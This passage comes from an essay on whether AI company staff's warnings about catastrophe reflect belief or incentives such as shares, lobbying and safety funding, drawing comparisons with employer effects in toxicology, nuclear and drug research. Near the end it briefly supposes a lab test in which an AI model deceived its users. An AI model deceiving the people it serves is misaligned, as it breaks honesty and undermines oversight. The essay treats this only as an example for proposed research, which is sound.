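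Departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. If the most worried employees tend to leave, a survey of current staff will understate the concern the work has produced. Comparing current and former employees would help, especially if the comparison included people who left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a move to another city.

### Why employees warn about their own products

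#### Speaking against their interest

Coxon says that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and that their warnings are "not a marketing stunt". If so, warnings from inside a company deserve extra weight because they could bring regulation and frighten customers. Some insiders have made remarks that would not obviously help sell a product. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

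These two still work for the companies, however, and giving a warning is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Staying can be consistent with their fears if they think AI would be more dangerous without them, but they might also stay because they enjoy the work and the money. An outsider can't tell which reason matters more.

#### Recruiting the worried

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously. Much of the staff's concern about AI safety therefore probably predates their jobs there.

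*Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei is concerned about new employees joining for the money, a milder claim than the title suggests. If new employees are joining Anthropic for the money, they should be less worried about AI than the early ones. Recruitment is a weaker explanation for the senior signatories at Meta and Google, because those companies didn't begin as refuges for safety researchers.

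#### Warnings that help the company

Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, think the warnings serve the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would make frontier companies assess risks, accept outside testing, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up protecting the companies they are supposed to restrain.

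The argument is plausible because many of the costs of following rules are about the same for large and small companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion available. If testing and paperwork cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of that money on them each year, while a start-up with $200 million would spend half of its money in the first year.

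The waiting period fits the charge less well, because it would hold back whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up. A market leader that cared only about profit would want rules that burdened smaller companies without delaying its own next model.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the reverse, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Both men distrust the companies' warnings, but Sacks claims companies want regulation because it protects them, whereas Bores's complaint implies that they don't want it and talk about danger to look responsible. Evidence for one complaint will therefore often be evidence against the other.

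A third version is that talk of danger attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because it was written for investors. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If its leaders had believed that fear attracts investors, they would have had good reason to stress the danger there. Prospectuses have to list risks that could harm the business, so even the brief warning may have been included more for legal reasons than because the company believed it.

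#### Shares and loyalty

The prospectus fits better with the idea that money discourages criticism. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If this is common, companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are.

Companies can use shares to keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. Vesting puts milder pressure on employees, who lose their unvested shares if they leave early or are dismissed. Employees may still worry under either arrangement, but they have a financial reason not to say so.

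The prospectus also shows how far a company's plans can diverge from its public requests. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Three months earlier, Amodei had signed a request for tools to slow that process. The two positions are consistent if he thinks only a slowdown covering every company would help. Outsiders can't tell whether he believes this or wanted credit for caution and expected no slowdown to happen.

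### What would separate these explanations

The employees who have spoken publicly may not be typical of their colleagues, and nobody has published a representative survey of how likely company staff think a catastrophe is.

Anthropic could add such a question to its staff survey. The anonymous answers could then be compared with what employees say under their own names. If employees gave higher probabilities anonymously, as Coxon's account predicts, money or loyalty would probably be discouraging criticism. Their public warnings would seem less sincere if the anonymous probabilities were lower. Outsiders would have to run the survey, because employees may not trust their employer to keep the answers anonymous.

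Anthropic's stock-market listing offers a way to study whether owning shares affects employees' optimism about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that going public could let employees sell some of their shares. Researchers could question the same people before and after they sold, and compare them with colleagues who kept their shares. The company's market value also fell from $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion within about ten days, which cut the value of employees' shares by up to 43%. If employees' financial stake influences their expectations for AI, a fall like that should lower those expectations, even when they have learned nothing new about the technology.

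To separate the effect of whom it hires from the effect of working there, a company could ask new employees for their forecasts in their first week and again a year later. It would also need to survey those who had left, because if the most worried employees quit, the average forecast would become more optimistic even if nobody had changed their mind.

Lobbying records could help decide between Sacks's view and Bores's. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would support bills with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small companies. One that only wanted to appear responsible would call for rules in general but fight the bills that applied to it. A company whose staff sincerely feared a catastrophe should accept rules that would take away its own lead, such as the waiting period in Amodei's plan, even if they wouldn't hurt any smaller rival.

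## Funding and employer effects in AI and in other sciences

Researchers outside companies can also have money at stake in AI. Some university researchers have company grants, and many safety researchers depend on donors who worry about AI. To test whether this money affects what researchers expect, a study would have to record who funds each of them and ask for their forecasts. Searches of arXiv, including papers from 2025 and 2026, turned up no such study, though a journal may have published one.

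Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 31% of people who work on AI, but only 4% of the public, would let companies train models on copyrighted material without consent. They suggest a possible conflict of interest, because such a rule could help AI practitioners build products faster and earn more. But they pooled academics with company staff, so their results can't show whether the people with most to gain were the most in favour. In the UCL survey, academics and company staff differed by only four points on training data.

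*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tested whether AI researchers' views on governing possibly conscious AI varied with their age, gender, religiosity, politics and use of AI tools. The analysis left out employer and funding.

A study of podcast guests by Koçak and colleagues, which controlled for topic, gender and date, comes closest to a test. Compared with pure academics, guests with both academic and industry backgrounds had about 47% lower odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one. The odds were 55% lower for technical staff in industry and 43% lower for industry leaders. Only the leaders were also clearly more likely to reach optimistic conclusions.

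Academics with industry ties talked about AI's risks more like company staff than like other academics. This fits an incentive effect, but optimistic academics may also be more likely to take company work. The guests were speaking in public, whereas the AI Impacts survey was anonymous and found no difference between the two sectors' median estimates for extremely bad outcomes. Company ties may therefore affect what people say more than what they believe, though the guests and the survey respondents were very different groups.

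### How much company money reaches AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared how large technology companies support universities with how tobacco companies once did. They found that at least two large technology companies had been top-level sponsors of the NeurIPS conference every year since 2015, and more than five in some recent years. All but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of these companies.

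NeurIPS authors make up a large part of the AI Impacts samples, so many respondents had attended or published at an event that technology companies helped pay for. This sponsorship could shift the opinion of the whole field, but it can't explain why two people at the same conference disagree, because it reaches optimists and pessimists alike.

Co-authorship is easier to count than funding. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The trend may since have reversed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical papers with a company author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021.

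Company authors are still common. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers 44,832 AI papers posted on arXiv in 2025. Of these, 18,335 had only academic authors, 2,594 had only industry authors and 7,441 had both. The other 16,462 had unknown affiliations, but when the research team checked 50 of them by hand, 62% had only academic authors and 30% had both kinds. If that small sample is typical, roughly a third of all the papers had at least one company author.

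*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used the funders named in each paper to track direct funding, so it misses any support the authors didn't mention.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 authors of a paper on AI regulation had company affiliations that the paper didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI start-ups. Readers should have known about these ties, but the regulation paper is poor evidence that they changed anyone's opinion, because the other 12 authors endorsed the same recommendations.

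### Why exposure does not show influence

A funder can change what a field publishes without changing researchers' views. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the American tobacco industry set up a council that had spent more than $130 million on research by 1986 and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was sound, but the people who chose the projects rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and sought out work that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets.

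The same thing could happen with opinions about AI. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers are optimistic, and a company gives grants to 20 of the optimists. All of the funded researchers are then optimistic, compared with 30 of the other 80, or 38%. A survey would find this gap even though the grants changed no one's opinion. If optimists were better at winning grants of every kind, a gap could appear even if the company ignored their opinions.

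Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, but no comparable set exists for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla believe that company funding distorts research whatever the motive, but their evidence for this comes mainly from other fields.

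Studies would also need to separate influence from other effects of company involvement. Since 2018, papers with company authors have described the details needed to repeat their experiments more fully than purely academic papers have. This is a reason not to assume that company involvement makes research worse in every way, though it isn't evidence about the authors' optimism.

### Toxicologists with different employers

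Toxicologists are a useful comparison for AI researchers because toxicologists share a discipline but work for companies, universities and governments. They often judge whether a chemical that harms animals will also harm people. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. (Nancy Neil published the full study in 1992 under the name Kraus.) Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

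Company toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on human health, but less confident when a test had found that a chemical caused cancer.

In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) asked the British Toxicology Society similar questions, and 312 of its 857 members replied. The table shows the share of each group that agreed with each statement.

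| Employer | Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' (Britain) | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will do so in humans (Britain) | Same statement about cancer (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51.7% | 29.7% | 22% |
| Government | 50.0% | 35.2% | 52.7% |
| Universities | 36.9% | 39.3% | 48.9% |

In Britain, company toxicologists' agreement fell by 22 points when the statement was about cancer, while academics' agreement hardly changed. Incentives could explain the drop, since evidence that a chemical causes cancer can cost its manufacturer a lot of money. Company toxicologists were more willing than academics to accept animal tests in principle, so a general distrust of the tests could not explain it.

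However, agreement also fell by 15 points among government toxicologists, who had no product to defend. Toxicologists have scientific reasons to treat cancer results differently. Most of the British respondents (86%) agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some animals develop cancer only at very high doses. Industry toxicologists tested chemicals for safety more often than academics did, so they may have been more aware of this problem.

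The British employer gap on the cancer question was only about ten points, which chance could produce in a sample of around 116 company toxicologists and 82 academics. The American gap was 27 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the differences had little to do with employers' interests. British academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than company toxicologists to rate suntanning as a moderate or high risk, and the same was true of alcohol. Chemical companies have no obvious reason to want their staff to think suntanning is safe. Academics may be more cautious about health risks, or more cautious toxicologists may prefer universities.

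The academics also included a higher share of women than the company toxicologists, 38% compared with 23%. Women gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards. But if women and men differed by 25 points on a question, the different shares of women would add only about four points to the gap between employers. Slovic and colleagues concluded that separating the causes would require research designed to do so.

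In a Canadian survey, toxicologists' technical judgments also varied with their employer, gender and general outlook on society (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*). But only 21 of the 150 respondents (14%) worked mainly for private industry, so the survey adds little to the evidence about company pay.

### Nuclear waste and nanotechnology

The toxicology surveys compared people in one discipline. In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers in several disciplines and checked whether employers still mattered after allowing for the differences between fields.

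Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear power and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

This is some of the best evidence that an employer effect can be more than a difference in training. Money isn't clearly the cause, though, because federal scientists had no share in nuclear companies' profits, yet their views leaned the same way as the consultants'. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the most dangerous waste, so loyalty to an employer's mission might matter as much as pay. People who were relaxed about nuclear power may also have been more willing to take such jobs. Even a modest difference can be statistically significant in a survey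 of this size.

Maria Powell's 2007 interviews covered two groups of nanotechnology scientists at one large American research university. One group developed materials that use extremely small structures and particles, and the other studied the materials' effects on health and the environment. Most of the developers thought the technology posed no new or substantial risks, while most of the others worried that it might.

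Since everyone had the same employer, a company salary can't explain the split. But the developers were typically physicists, chemists and engineers, and the others toxicologists, epidemiologists and public health scientists, so the interviews couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of developing a technology. A separate survey of nanotechnology specialists found that views differed by training but not by a specialist's role in the technology. Physicists and chemists mostly saw opportunity, while toxicologists and life scientists saw both benefits and risks.

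These results don't fit the idea that people who make a technology have more doubts about it than people further from the work. Powell's developers considered a narrower range of uncertainties than their colleagues and were less likely to think that concerns about the risks had a scientific basis. They may have known more about whether the materials would work, which is a different question from whether the materials would harm anyone.

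The nuclear and nanotechnology studies suggest comparing AI researchers at companies with those at universities within the same subfield, because subfields differed more than employers did in Gates's interviews.

### Company-sponsored drug studies

Medicine has much more evidence on the effects of funding. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Cochrane is an organisation that summarises medical evidence.

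Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that a treatment worked, with a plausible range of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The design flaws covered by standard checks didn't explain the difference. Other possible explanations are that companies test their drugs against weak alternatives or leave disappointing results unpublished. Companies might also sponsor large studies only of drugs that already looked promising, in which case part of the difference would reflect good choices of what to test.

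Another result in the review is more relevant to opinions. Conclusions in sponsored studies matched the studies' own results at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. If conclusions matched in 80% of the other studies, they would match in about 66% of sponsored ones. Because this compares what researchers found with what they said about it, a difference in the drugs themselves is a less likely explanation. The estimate rests on only six papers, though, and the true figure could be close to 1.

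*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that language-technology researchers should worry about company ties, and cites two further results in support. Clinical trials were more likely to report positive results when their lead researchers had financial ties to a company. Nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. The clinical trial result is more relevant to AI because it concerns personal ties and not just study funding, but it too measures what researchers published.

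### Money that rewards concern

If company money can encourage optimism, money for AI safety could encourage concern. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*, a machine-compiled reference page, estimates that philanthropists gave $110 million to $130 million to AI safety in 2024 and that the field had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025. These rough figures imply a little over $100,000 per job, although some of the money pays for things other than salaries and some safety staff work for companies.

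This is very little compared with what AI companies spend, but it could still strongly affect a small field. Someone at a safety organisation who stops expecting a catastrophe may lose their job, colleagues and standing, all of which a machine-learning professor who reaches the same conclusion would keep.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four channels through which the field develops and spreads its ideas: online communities that include career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with prizes. According to a talk summary from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Ahmed studies how this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe the field more bluntly as "propped up by its own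 spiral of reproduced urgency".

A donor who fears extinction could plausibly start such a spiral by paying for forecasts and prizes. The results would persuade new people to join, and their work would give the donor more reason to worry. But papers, forums and prizes spread ideas in every field, including correct ones, so their presence doesn't show that the money created the concern. Showing that would require evidence that researchers became more worried after receiving funding or less worried after losing it.

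The paper seems to have drawn no detailed published reply, though others have answered related criticisms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that talk of extinction helps technology companies by creating hype and attracting investment. It argues that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed led more people to worry. It adds that warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now. These are reasonable answers to the claim about companies, but they don't address whether grants and prizes affect what safety researchers believe.

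Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. If university departments wouldn't have paid for this research, outside money may have been the only way to do it. But the researchers could then have fewer colleagues who start from different assumptions and ask awkward questions.

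Two observations count against the simplest version of the criticism. Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, yet the sceptics who took part finished with almost the same low estimates they started with. Some people who give high estimates, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, also don't depend on philanthropic money. Neither observation is decisive, because a few weeks on a funded project is very different from a funded career, and company safety teams recruit from the same community that the donors support.

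A better test would compare the forecasts of safety researchers who do similar work but are funded by philanthropists, governments or companies. Sudden losses of funding could also help, such as when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and cut off a source of AI safety grants for reasons unrelated to the recipients' beliefs. If researchers had forecast AI risk before and after the collapse, a drop in the forecasts of those who lost grants, but not of similar researchers who kept theirs, would have suggested that the grants helped sustain their concern.

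### How well the comparison carries over

The drug studies provide the strongest evidence that company money matters, but they are the least comparable to surveys of AI researchers. A sponsor can affect a drug study through its design, its analysis and the decision to publish. None of these applies when a researcher enters a probability in an anonymous questionnaire. We therefore can't use the figure of 1.27 to estimate how much more optimistic company funding makes an AI researcher.

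The safety tests that AI companies publish about their own models are a closer parallel to the drug results, because the company chooses the tests and decides what to release. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. This put pressure on what the scientists wrote, but a scientist could comply and still be privately worried.

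The toxicology and nuclear surveys are a better match because they asked scientists for opinions. They make it plausible that employers affect AI researchers' views, even within one field. Neil and colleagues saw the gap in opinion between scientists with different employers as a natural result of ambiguous evidence. Slovic similarly argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that scientists' values influence their views most at the limits of their expertise. Forecasts of what advanced AI will do to humanity are well beyond those limits, so an employer effect could be at least as large as in toxicology.

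The AI surveys show such a gap on some questions but not others. The Pew survey's 21-point gap over trust in AI companies is similar in size to the gaps over animal tests, falling between the British and American figures, but the AI Impacts survey found no such gap over extremely bad outcomes. This may be because AI companies and chemical companies have different commercial incentives. A chemical company benefits if people believe its product is harmless. An AI company benefits from that belief too, but it also benefits if people believe its product is extremely powerful, which can make a catastrophe seem more likely.

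The paired questions from toxicology could help test this. A survey could ask AI researchers whether laboratory tests generally predict how AI systems will behave in the real world, and then whether a test in which a model deceived its users is good evidence that it would do so after release. If company researchers trusted the tests as much as academics in the same subfield did, but trusted them less when the result was bad for the product, incentives would be a likely explanation. If they were equally doubtful on both questions, their knowledge of the tests would be a more likely one.
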